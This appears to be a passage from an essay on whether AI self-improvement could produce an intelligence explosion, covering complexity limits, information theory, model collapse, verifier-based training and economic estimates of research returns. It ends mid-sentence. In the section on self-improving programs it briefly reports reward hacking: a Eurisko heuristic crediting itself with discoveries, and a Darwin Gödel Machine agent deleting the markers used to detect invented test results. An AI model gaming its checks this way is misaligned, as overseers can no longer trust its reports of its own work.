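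McDermott (2012), in *Theorem (informal statement)*, claimed that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. But Chalmers had asked only for a method that people can easily improve, and McDermott's version is much stricter. Each round of improvement must yield a program that quickly solves every solvable problem up to a certain size from a class like 3-SAT, and that size must keep growing with the number of rounds. If each round is itself quick, the result follows roughly like this:

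1. Take any 3-SAT puzzle with n variables.
2. Run enough rounds for the guaranteed size to reach n. The number of rounds grows only as a power of n.
3. Give the puzzle to the resulting program, which also needs only a power of n steps.
4. The total is still a power of n, so this is a fast method for 3-SAT, and P = NP.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon accepted that P probably differs from NP, but replied that an explosion doesn't need a program that can quickly solve every hard 3-SAT puzzle. People can't do that either, and the program only has to improve until it vastly outperforms them. Muehlhauser reported that McDermott agreed with this reply. The reply left open McDermott's other doubt, about whether any existing method is extendible enough.

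Chalmers gave a similar answer to another commentator, Selmer Bringsjord, who had argued that ordinary computers can never produce a machine of a higher computational class. Chalmers pointed out that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same class. If so, that class spans an enormous range of intelligence, and there is no reason to think that people are near the top.

The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* explains that results of this kind have little effect on practical work because they usually concern exact answers in the worst case, while people mostly want good answers in typical cases. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list, is as hard as 3-SAT in the worst case. Yet researchers have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest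 possible length. The essay also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that robots wouldn't need to solve arbitrary NP problems to defeat humanity, only to have better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us.

Yampolskiy was more pessimistic in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. He argued that if some problems will always have only approximate solutions, any improvement in those solutions will come from more hardware rather than higher intelligence. The travelling salesman problem is a counterexample, because better algorithms have produced much better approximations on the same machines. He also called an improvement "trivial" if it stays within one complexity class, but noted that the factors this classification ignores can matter a great deal in practice.

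He also cites a result closer to the question of self-improvement. For many hard problems, theorists have proved that already having the solution to a slightly different version doesn't make the worst case fundamentally easier. If AI design were like that, each generation might gain little from the previous design. But this is again a worst-case result, and engineers nearly always start from the last design because it saves them work.

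The writer Ramez Naam, whom *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length, supposed that designing a machine of intelligence N takes N² units of work. He concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design an AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. This figure is √2 divided by 2, and it assumes that a team of intelligence 1 can build only a machine of intelligence 1, but in his example the team had just built a machine of intelligence 2.

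A later version of the model corrects this by having a machine of intelligence 1 build one of intelligence 2, which takes 4 units of work. The new machine can do 8 units in the same time, so it builds a machine of intelligence √8, or 2.83. The next machines reach 3.36, 3.67 and 3.83, and none ever passes 4. Naam concluded that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway.

The essay objected that he had held computing resources fixed. His series also stops at 4 because every machine designs its successor from scratch. If each machine instead starts from its own design and has to design only the changes, the series runs 1, 2, 3.16, 4.41, 5.72 and so on. This series grows without limit, but its steps approach 1.5, so it isn't an explosion either.

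### Felten's logarithm

The computer scientist Ed Felten suggested even weaker returns in January 2018, on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. Like Thorstad, he cited chess as evidence, where Elo ratings rose almost linearly for more than 30 years while computing power and algorithmic efficiency both grew exponentially. He asked what would happen if designing machines worked the same way, so that multiplying a machine's intelligence by a given factor added only a fixed amount to its performance as a designer.

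Felten's model makes the growth rate of intelligence I proportional to its logarithm. With a suitable unit of time T,

dI/dT = log I

The logarithm changes very slowly. As I goes from 1 million to 2 million, its natural logarithm rises only from 13.8 to 14.5. The growth rate has therefore been close to its present value for most of the time so far, and I is roughly T · log I. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log I ≈ log T + log(log I), and the last term is comparatively small. So log I is roughly log T, and

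I ≈ T · log T

Starting from I = 2, intelligence reaches about 7,800 after 1,000 units of time and about 15.5 million after a million units. A thousand times as much time brings about 2,000 times as much intelligence. Growth still accelerates slightly and never stops, but nobody would call it an explosion. (Felten wouldn't have called every exponential an explosion either. His savings account, he remarked, was growing exponentially at 1% a year.)

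The conclusion depends on an assumption that the chess record doesn't test, which is that a given level of design performance adds a fixed amount to intelligence. It might instead add a fixed percentage, as when a training method makes any model of its kind 5% cheaper to train. The equation is then

dI/dT = I · log I

and log I itself grows exponentially, which is much faster than ordinary exponential growth. Suppose that both equations have a factor of 0.1 on the right and start from I = 2. After 30 units of time, Felten's version gives about 5.7 and the other gives about 1.1 million. Design performance is the logarithm of intelligence in both.

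AI design resembles chess in that both involve searching an enormous number of possibilities, and the easy gains may come first in both. But a chess program that wins more games doesn't make the next chess computer faster, while a better AI designer may improve both the software and the hardware that the next one uses. Felten found it very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns like those in chess, though he acknowledged that nobody can be sure. He thought people who predict an explosion had the burden of explaining why machine design wouldn't have them. Thirty years of chess ratings can't settle the question, because they fit both equations equally well.

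## What a system must learn from outside itself

Running a program for longer can help it use information it already has, but can't reveal the result of a coin flip that the program has no data about. If the coin is fair, the program will guess right half the time, whether it answers at once or runs for a year.

The general rule is called the data-processing inequality. Let M be a fact about the world, X the data a system has about it, and Y anything the system works out from X without further contact with M. Then

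I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; X)

Here I is Shannon's mutual information, the number of bits of uncertainty about one thing that disappear, on average, when someone learns the other. (It is the statistical counterpart of the quantity in Levin's conservation of information.)

Suppose a witness reports how the coin landed and is right 90% of the time. The report removes about 0.53 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. The program can summarise the report or train a successor on a million copies of it, but the successor will still be right at most 90% of the time. A second, equally accurate witness who makes mistakes independently would raise the total removed to about 0.74 bits.

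The inequality limits what a system can learn about facts that don't follow from its data, such as how a particular patient will react to a drug. It doesn't account for how much computation a task takes, so a system can still gain by working out the consequences of information it already has, as a program does when it teaches itself Go.

### How much one result can tell a learner

A system that acts in the world gets new data, but sometimes very little. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, learning whether it passed or failed supplies on average

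H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is 50%, which is the maximum, 0.47 bits at 10% and only 0.08 bits at 1%. A success at 1% is a surprise worth log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, but it happens only once in 100 attempts, and each failure supplies about 0.014 bits.

A million such attempts therefore supply at most about 81,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes. Forty pages of English contain about as much, at roughly one bit per letter. This is one reason to let a system read before it starts experimenting. A system can also get more information from each attempt by running 20 separate tests instead of one, or by choosing tasks that it solves about half the time.

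### Benthall's argument

In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015), Sebastian Benthall, then at Berkeley's School of Information, used the need for data to argue against an intelligence explosion. He started from Bostrom's model, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving the system divided by its resistance to improvement, or "recalcitrance". If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If resistance also rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a steady rate and there is no explosion.

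Benthall then asked how resistance behaves for one essential ability, prediction. He described an ideal predictor by Bayes's rule:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) · P(H) / P(D)

In the coin example, H is the hypothesis that the coin landed heads and D is the witness's report of heads. P(H), the prior, is 0.5. P(D | H), the chance of that report if the coin did land heads, is 0.9. P(D), the overall chance of that report, is 0.5. The rule gives a 90% probability of heads. Benthall listed four things that a predictor could improve:

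- **Accuracy.** Many programs only approximate Bayes's rule, but none can do better than apply it perfectly.
- **Speed.** Better algorithms can speed up the calculation until they reach the limit of the hardware.
- **The prior.** By definition, the prior contains whatever the agent believes before it sees any data. Benthall argued that an agent therefore can't improve it intelligently and could only happen to have a good one.
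- **Data.** There is no fixed limit to how much better data can make predictions, but collecting them requires contact with the world.

He concluded that a system trying to predict better would mainly need faster hardware and better data, and that changing its own algorithms would not be enough for an explosion. How hard the hardware and data are to get depends on the system's surroundings. He suggested that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who controls data and storage, though he acknowledged that his argument wasn't decisive.

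When Benthall posted *Don't Fear the Reaper* on the forum LessWrong, readers objected that he had shown only that improvement must stop somewhere. If the limit is far above human level, a system could still become dangerous before reaching it. One reader pointed out that Benthall's argument works only if resistance rises at least in proportion to intelligence within the range that matters, and that he had given little support for this.

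The same reader thought that Bayes's rule leaves out most of what makes reasoning difficult. If reasoning were just applying the rule, people would differ only in their speed and data. Much of the skill lies in estimating P(D | H) well with little data and memory, and a system can get better at this by learning from experience or by optimising its methods "in a box". This seems right, since a doctor and a first-year student can read the same test results, but the doctor knows much better which illnesses would produce them.

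The reader replied that a new AI with internet access wouldn't run short of data immediately, because it would have a "data overhang", meaning far more data than it could process in any reasonable time. But the reader agreed that strictly limiting its access would slow an explosion.

An overhang helps only with questions that existing data can answer. A system that read every published chemistry paper might notice a pattern that no person had read widely enough to see. But no archive contains the results of training a network design that nobody has tried. To get those results, the system would have to run the experiment. Experiments in AI research mostly require computers, which the system may already have.

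### Training on generated text

Language models can write unlimited text, but experiments that became well known in 2024 suggested that training on it makes them worse. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) describes a leading study of this "model collapse", in which models trained on other models' output gradually lost information about the original data. Diversity fell quickly, and rare items disappeared first. This happened in simple statistical models, language models and image generators.

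Rare items disappear first because each model learns from a finite sample. If a phrase appears in one sentence in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 sentences has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model that copies the frequencies in such a sample will never produce the phrase, so later models trained on its output can't learn it.

Collapse depends heavily on what happens to the real data. Suppose a program estimates the average height of a population from 10,000 people whose heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm. Its estimate will typically be off by about 0.1 cm. In each later round, it generates 10,000 people whose heights vary around its current estimate, then estimates the average again.

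If the invented people replace the earlier data, each round adds an independent error of about 0.1 cm. The typical error is 1 cm after 100 rounds and 10 cm after 10,000.

If the program keeps all the earlier data, the new batch makes up half the total in the second round, a third in the next, and so on, so its error counts for less each time. In units of the first squared error, the total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

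so the typical error never exceeds 0.13 cm, however many rounds there are. Keeping the real data prevents collapse here. But the estimate also never becomes better than it was at the start, as the data-processing inequality requires, whereas measuring another 10,000 real people would reduce the typical error to 0.07 cm.

### Zenil's theorem and its revisions

Hector Zenil, who works on algorithmic information theory at King's College London, set out to prove that training of this kind can't lead to an intelligence explosion. In his model, P is the distribution of real data and Q_t is the distribution that the model in round t generates. A share α_t of the next training set is fresh real data and the rest comes from the current model, so the training set has the distribution

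P′_t = α_t · P + (1 − α_t) · Q_t

The next model is the one that fits this mixture best. Zenil measured fit by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to record data from one distribution with a code designed for another. Standard language model training minimises this divergence or something close to it.

He argued that recursive self-improvement requires autonomy, which he took to mean that α_t approaches zero. An earlier version of the paper made three main claims:

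- With no real data and finite samples, the model's diversity falls on average in every round, until it produces only a narrow range of outputs.
- As α_t approaches zero, the average of the model's output drifts away from the true average like a random walk.
- Several models that learn from one another's output collapse too, though perhaps more slowly.

Zenil concluded that collapse "must occur" under the autonomy condition, whatever the architecture. He also claimed that searching for the programs that generated the data could avoid the limit set by the data-processing inequality.

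The latest version, which has co-authors, corrects two earlier formulations that it calls "too strong". It separates three cases.

Suppose a model trains only on its own output, with no real data, but can generate unlimited samples and fit them exactly. The distribution that best fits samples from the current model's distribution, Q_t, is Q_t itself. The next model is therefore identical to the current one, so the system neither collapses nor improves.

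Suppose each model copies the output frequencies in N samples from the one before it. Diversity, measured as the chance that two random outputs differ, then falls on average by a fraction 1/N per round. It halves in about 690 rounds with 1,000 samples per round, and in about 690,000 rounds with a million.

**Fresh real data.** If each model fits its mixture exactly, then

Q_{t+1} − P = (1 − α_t) · (Q_t − P)

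so each round multiplies the gap between the model and reality by 1 − α_t. With only partly real training sets, the gap shrinks to nothing exactly when the shares α_t add up to infinity. Zenil's example is α_t = 1/(t + 2), which gives shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The shares approach zero, yet after 99 rounds only 1% of the original gap remains, and it keeps shrinking. If the shares were 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum would be finite and half the gap would remain forever.

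So collapse isn't guaranteed just because the share of real data shrinks towards zero. But the earlier warning about drift still applies if every round adds a random error of the same size. With no real data, the typical error after 10,000 rounds is 100 times that of a single round. With a constant 1% of real data, the typical error levels off at about seven times that of a single round. If the share keeps falling towards zero, the error grows without limit, unless larger samples make each round's error smaller.

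The latest version also accepts that searching for programs is subject to the data-processing inequality, and that an autonomous system may keep looking for outside evidence. This removes the main weakness of the original argument, which treated independence from people as independence from data. A scientist working alone in a laboratory is independent of other people but still gets data from every experiment.

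The remaining conclusion is that a system does not improve just by generating text and retraining on it. That is well supported, but few accounts of an intelligence explosion rely on such a loop. The hypothetical company described earlier instead tests 200 proposed changes to its training code and keeps only four.

In a small experiment, Zenil's team also picked 48 rules from a collection of 11,250, each of which generates a sequence of 0s and 1s. They showed a program the first eight symbols of each sequence and gave it 14 rounds to find the rule. In the closed-loop version, the program's current best guess supplied each new symbol. In the other two versions, the true rule supplied it, either at a random position or at the position where the most likely remaining rules disagreed most.

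| Source of new symbols | Accuracy on the next 64 symbols | Rules found |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own guess | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| The true rule, at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| The true rule, at the most disputed position | 100% | 100% |

All three versions always agreed with the evidence they had accepted, so agreement didn't distinguish the ones that were improving. The closed loop failed, as expected, because it never received any new information about the rule. Picking out one rule in 11,250 takes about 13.5 bits, and the first eight symbols supply at most 8. Each answer adds at most one bit, so five or six answers should be about enough. The program that chose its questions needed five on average, while the program that got random answers needed about seven.

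Benthall treated the difficulty of getting data as largely dependent on the environment. The experiment suggests that this difficulty also depends on the system, because a better experimenter learns more from the same number of experiments.

### Training with a verifier

The paper calls the true rule a verifier, but the rule works more like a source of data, because it reveals correct answers. An ordinary verifier, such as a proof checker or a test suite, only tells good outputs from bad ones. It can still be very useful, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one, as it is for 3-SAT puzzles.

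Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 1% of the time. If it trains on all its answers, 99% of its examples are wrong and it learns to stay as it is. If a verifier first removes the wrong answers, a thousand attempts leave about ten correct examples. Zenil gives a formula for this kind of selection:

P_w(x) = w(x) · P(x) / Z

Here P(x) is the probability of output x before selection, w(x) is 1 if x passes and 0 if it fails, and Z is the share of outputs that pass. The model now trains on P_w, which contains only correct answers, so his result about perfect self-imitation no longer applies. Selection shifts the training distribution by log₂(1/Z) bits, or 6.6 bits when Z is 1%, which equals the information gained from a single success at those odds.

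Selection can't help if the model never succeeds. If the model succeeds once in a trillion attempts, selection works in principle but not in practice. The tasks must therefore be hard enough to teach the model something but easy enough for it to solve occasionally, and someone has to supply them.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single language model write its own programming tasks and then try to solve them, with Python as the verifier. Each task consists of a program, an input and the output the program produces from it. Given the other parts, the model has to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or write a program that fits several examples.

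Training repeats this cycle:

1. The model looks at some of its earlier tasks and writes different ones.
2. Python runs each new program to get the correct output. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky software packages, or give different outputs when run twice.
3. The model attempts each task several times, which gives an estimate of how hard the task is.
4. Python checks the model's answers. The model gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer and a penalty for wrong or badly formatted ones.
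5. The model also gets a reward for each task it wrote, and training adjusts its weights to increase both kinds of reward.

The reward for writing a task is 1 − r̄, where r̄ is the share of attempts that succeed, but it is zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a task that the model solves once and 0.125 for one that it solves seven times. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the model can still solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty.

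For tasks that require writing a program, the model gets only half the examples, and Python tests its program on all of them. This makes it harder to pass by listing the known answers instead of finding the pattern.

The main experiments used versions of Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models. The team gave the training loop only one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and noted that the model could have started without it. They then tested the models on standard sets of coding and mathematics problems written by people. These are the average scores for the coding versions, where size is the number of weights:

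| Model size | Coding before | Coding after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
| 7 billion | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| 14 billion | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |

The 7-billion-parameter model's combined average rose from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 examples chosen by people. Larger models gained more overall. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model seemed to stop improving, while the two larger ones were still getting better after 200 training steps.

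The results were weaker in some comparisons. In mathematics alone, three 7-billion-parameter models trained on human-written mathematics problems scored between 41.6 and 45.8, all higher than the method's 39.1. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, the method raised the combined average from 16.0 to 19.2, but training on human-written problems raised it to 20.5.

"Zero data" also describes only this last stage of training. The models had already learned from a huge amount of text, much of it written by people, and people wrote Python and designed the rewards. The large gains in mathematics are surprising because the model practised only on programming tasks. Those tasks probably taught it to reason in longer, more careful steps, and so to make better use of what it already knew. They probably taught it few new mathematical facts.

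A rough count supports this. Each training step includes 192 task-solving answers. If each pass-or-fail result supplies at most one bit, the results from 200 steps supply at most 38,400 bits, or less than 5 kilobytes, which is much less than the text of a typical mathematics textbook. This count leaves out the extra attempts used to estimate difficulty and the program outputs that Python provides for the tasks.

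### Where verifiers work and where they don't

Zenil doesn't consider systems like this closed, because the test of success doesn't depend on the model's own estimate of the right answer. But Python is a program, so a seed program could include a copy of it and run as a closed system in Mahoney's sense, as a self-taught Go player can. Python's answers give the model no new information about the world, since they follow from the tasks and the rules of the language. They help because the model couldn't reliably compute them itself.

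For self-improvement, then, the source of the verifier matters less than whether its judgement stays independent of the model. In programming, formal mathematics and games with fixed rules, a computer can supply that judgement whenever needed. In most other fields, the closest equivalent is an experiment, which also provides new data but takes longer and may give an unclear result.

A verifier can also test for the wrong thing. Zenil mentions benchmarks that systems learn to game, and proof checkers that accept a valid proof of a statement that doesn't express what people wanted. A program meant to run faster might pass a speed test by recognising the test's inputs and printing stored answers. Selecting for high scores would then favour that program over one with a smaller but real speedup.

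Asking another language model to judge answers that no program can check is only a partial solution, because the two models may make the same mistakes. Zenil's team tested 26 models on simple sequences of digits and compared how their predictions departed from any mixture of the simple rules the team had listed. These departures correlated at 0.47 between models from the same family and 0.29 between models from different families. The evidence is tentative, because the team chose this comparison after seeing another result and the correlations may partly reflect how they were calculated. But it gives some reason to be cautious when one model approves another's work, especially if the same company trained both.

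Some questions have no quick check. Nobody can run a program to find out whether a research field will prove fruitful in ten years, or whether a medicine has harmful effects that appear only after decades of use. In AI research, a lab can measure within minutes whether a change makes its training code run faster, but it may need months of training to learn whether a new design produces a better large model.

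## Whether improvements speed up further improvement

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to shorten the wait for the next one. Without this, a lab that can test changes to its training code within minutes may keep improving that code for years and never set off an explosion. Yudkowsky's returns on cognitive reinvestment and Thorstad's point about ideas getting harder to find both concern this condition, and economists have since reduced it to a number they can try to estimate.

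### The returns to research

Returns to research, r, measure how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much useful work the same chips can do. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the number of chips stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort per month grows in step with efficiency. The time each doubling takes then follows:

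1. By the definition of r, efficiency doubles whenever cumulative effort grows by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. If a total grows by the same factor each time, so does the amount added to it. Each doubling of efficiency therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last.
3. Twice as many AI researchers are at work during each doubling as during the last.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

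With r = 1.5, this factor is 0.79. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take 9.5, 7.6 and 6 months. The total time never exceeds 12 / (1 − 0.79), or about 58 months, no matter how many doublings there are. With r = 0.8, the factor is 1.19, and the doublings take 12, 14, 17 and 20 months. The software still improves itself forever, but ever more slowly. With r = 1, every doubling takes 12 months.

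Like Yudkowsky's k, the "reproduction number" r in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows whether progress is speeding up, not how fast it is. It compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, and the threshold is again 1. A lab with r = 0.8 that first doubles its software's efficiency in a month would make it a thousand times as efficient in about two years. A lab with r = 1.5 whose first doubling takes a year would need more than four years, even though only its progress is speeding up.

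### Estimates of r

Estimates of r come from years in which people did most of the research, because AI has not yet done all of it anywhere. If research effort grows by a steady percentage each year, cumulative effort eventually grows at the same rate, and r is then the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

The newest estimate comes from Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). His main evidence on efficiency was the fall in the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. He combined this with three estimates based on the cost of training models, and estimated that efficiency grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.92 a year, or about 2.5-fold annually. Staff numbers at the leading labs grew at 0.86, or about 2.4-fold, so r is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07.

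Earlier estimates vary a lot. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, then modelled how far and how fast such an explosion might go. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made separate estimates for several areas of AI, and Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs. Tadepalli lists their results beside his own:

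| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none given | 1–4 |

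Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values above and below 1. If the first doubling takes a year, a thousandfold gain takes about 3,600 years at r = 0.45, ten years at r = 1, eight years at r = 1.07 and less than three years at r = 2.52. An r only just above 1 therefore brings a barely noticeable acceleration.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) put Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r at between 1.2 and 1.9. Using these estimates, they calculated that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed at these levels after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared. They acknowledged that the data are limited and the models stylised.

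### What the estimates leave out

Researchers need chips for experiments, and the labs' supply of chips grew along with their staff. If some of the past progress came from the extra chips, attributing all of it to the staff gives an estimate that is too high for a future in which the number of chips stays fixed.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, showed that the result depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra computing. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose that labour L and computing K start at 1 each and contribute equally. If σ is 0.5, research effort is

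R = 2 / (1/L + 1/K)

With K fixed at 1, a hundred times as much labour raises R only to 1.98, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2. If σ is 1, R is the square root of LK, so a hundred times as much labour makes R ten times as large.

When σ is below 1, the supply of chips caps research effort. In Whitfill and Wu's model, an explosion from software alone then requires past discoveries to make new ones so much easier that progress would explode even with a fixed number of human researchers, which nobody sees happening. But their attempt to estimate σ from the labs' spending was inconclusive. A central unknown is whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments or need bigger ones as the largest models grow.

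Tadepalli set aside the supply of chips for experiments and questioned the assumption, made in a standard model with a single r, that enough weak researchers can substitute for an excellent one. He thought it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. So he distinguished efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers can run on the chips, from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

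Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the labs get ever more AI researchers, but they all wait for people to finish the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same number of AI researchers spread themselves over more and more tasks. His second condition is

r_C = k · s · g_h / ((1 − σ) · g_R) > 1

Here g_h is the growth rate of the "time horizon", the length of task at which an AI system succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures it. The share of the time horizon's growth due to software is s, and g_R is the growth of research effort. σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, and k describes how quickly long tasks become rare. With Tadepalli's value for k, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.

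His central values give r_C = 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, so capability is probably improving fast enough, and efficiency is the more likely obstacle. When he drew all inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warned that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he had chosen the ranges to cover the published evidence.

### Ord's result on the time round the loop

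With r = 1.5, the calculation fits infinitely many doublings into 58 months. A graph of efficiency would have a vertical asymptote at that date, with efficiency passing every finite level before it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubted that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Most people assume that improvement will reach some ceiling first. But he showed that even without a ceiling, the asymptote disappears once a model includes the time it takes to build each successor.

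Many models, he wrote, use an equation of the form

dA/dt = k · A^p

where A is the ability or efficiency of AI. (Ord calls the exponent r, but it isn't the returns to research. In the calculation above, p = 2 − 1/r, so an r of 1.5 gives a p of 1.33.) Any p above 1 produces a vertical asymptote, but only because the equation lets every tiny gain contribute to the next one immediately. In the example, the tenth doubling takes six weeks, the twentieth takes between four and five days, and the thirtieth takes about 11 hours. At present, as Chan and colleagues note, training a leading model can take three months or more.

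Suppose instead that each round of the loop takes at least some fixed minimum time. Then only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, however large, so A is still finite on that date. For example, if A starts at 10 and a yearly round adds A², A reaches 110, 12,210 and about 149 million in the first three years, but it never becomes infinite.

Ord proved that a vertical asymptote requires exactly two things:

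- The times taken by successive rounds must add up to a finite total.
- A must grow beyond every limit as the rounds continue.

If the rounds take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, infinitely many fit into one year, and adding just 1 to A each round is enough to produce an asymptote. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, and even the most extreme gains per round don't produce one. Shortening the rounds therefore matters more for producing an asymptote than making each improvement bigger.

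An early model by Solomonoff shows how each round of improvement might take less time than the last. He supposed that AI researchers took two years to double the speed of computers. The faster computers would run the same researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until speed became infinite after four years. Ord objected that chip factories can't be built in ever shorter times. He noted that some loops, such as improving the software around a model, are already very quick, but thought they would soon run out of gains if the model itself stayed the same.

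He thought it plausible that AI will first speed up progress by shortening the loop, and that the loop will then reach a minimum length. If each round still multiplies A by a constant, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, until it approaches a ceiling. In the example with r = 1.5, the doubling time falls to three months at the seventh doubling, almost four years in. If from then on each successor took three months and was twice as efficient as the last, efficiency would grow 16-fold a year.

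So Ord's result rules out an intelligence explosion only if the term means reaching infinity in a finite time. Good's argument requires growth that keeps getting faster, and a loop of fixed length allows that as long as the proportional gain per round keeps rising. Ord also pointed out that AI could be dangerous without changing the shape of the growth curve. A one-time tenfold speedup in research would still leave people dealing with a decade of progress every year.

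His analysis also implies that a value of r measured over a few years can neither confirm nor rule out a vertical asymptote in A, because whether A has one depends on what happens at every later level.

### Programs that improve programs

Engineers have built systems that improve their own code or the code used to train them, and these give some idea of what happens in practice. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, from around 1980, is the classic early example. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "look at extreme cases". It stored them in the same form as the ideas they applied to, so one heuristic could create or change another.

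Lenat used Eurisko to design fleets for a science-fiction war game called Traveller, and with its help he won the American championship in 1981 and again in 1982. But he regularly went through its results, discarding bad ideas and encouraging promising ones. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory and Eurisko 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. One heuristic gained a high rating by adding its own name to the records of valuable discoveries. Eurisko never became a system that could keep improving without him, and Lenat later spent decades building Cyc, a huge collection of common-sense knowledge that people largely wrote by hand.

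The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI presented in 2025, starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. It borrows Schmidhuber's idea of a machine that rewrites itself but replaces proofs with tests. Each round goes like this:

1. The system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those that score well and have produced few descendants.
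2. The agent's failures on a set of programming problems suggest a change to its code.
3. The agent edits its own code to make that change.
4. The new version attempts the problems, and it joins the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on one test, up from 20%, and 31% on another, up from 14%. The changes included better tools for viewing and editing files and a step that compared several attempted solutions. The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent made every change. That version did worse, which is some evidence that better coding helped the agents improve themselves.

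But the underlying language model never changed, so the agents could only learn to make better use of it. People also designed the archive, the rule for choosing agents and the tests. In a separate experiment that scored agents on not inventing test results, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect invented results.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, comes closer to a complete loop because it improved part of the process that trains its own language models. People give AlphaEvolve a program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini models then suggest changes, the system scores the results, and the best programs go into the next round of prompts. AlphaEvolve sped up one calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. DeepMind called such gains moderate and said they take months to feed back into the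 next version.

If each pass through that loop cut training time by only 1%, halving the training time would take 69 passes, or about 17 years at one pass every three months. These savings compound, but they would have to become much larger or much more frequent to cause an intelligence explosion.

By 2026, coding agents could run long series of experiments on training code. METR tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a task with an unusually good record of human work. In the speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours on each 1% gain, mostly on ideas that didn't work. At that rate, the 33-fold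 gain would have taken one person about 5,600 hours, or roughly three years of work.

The AI models started from a highly optimised version and could each spend up to $10,000. AI agents have so far made only small contributions to this task.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that picks apples. A robot with a two-metre reach soon strips the lower branches, and running it longer then achieves nothing. A taller robot would bring another burst of progress. An intelligence explosion would require the improvements from each burst to help build a more capable agent, and quickly enough each time. None of the systems above has shown this.

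### What the laboratories report

AI companies have much more evidence about this than anyone else, but they report nearly all of their published figures themselves, and outsiders can't check most of them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, includes a test in which Claude models speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Within about a year, the typical result rose from about 3 times the original speed to about 52 times. This looks very different from the NanoGPT result, perhaps partly because volunteers had already found most of the easy improvements there.

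Other company figures have risen just as sharply:

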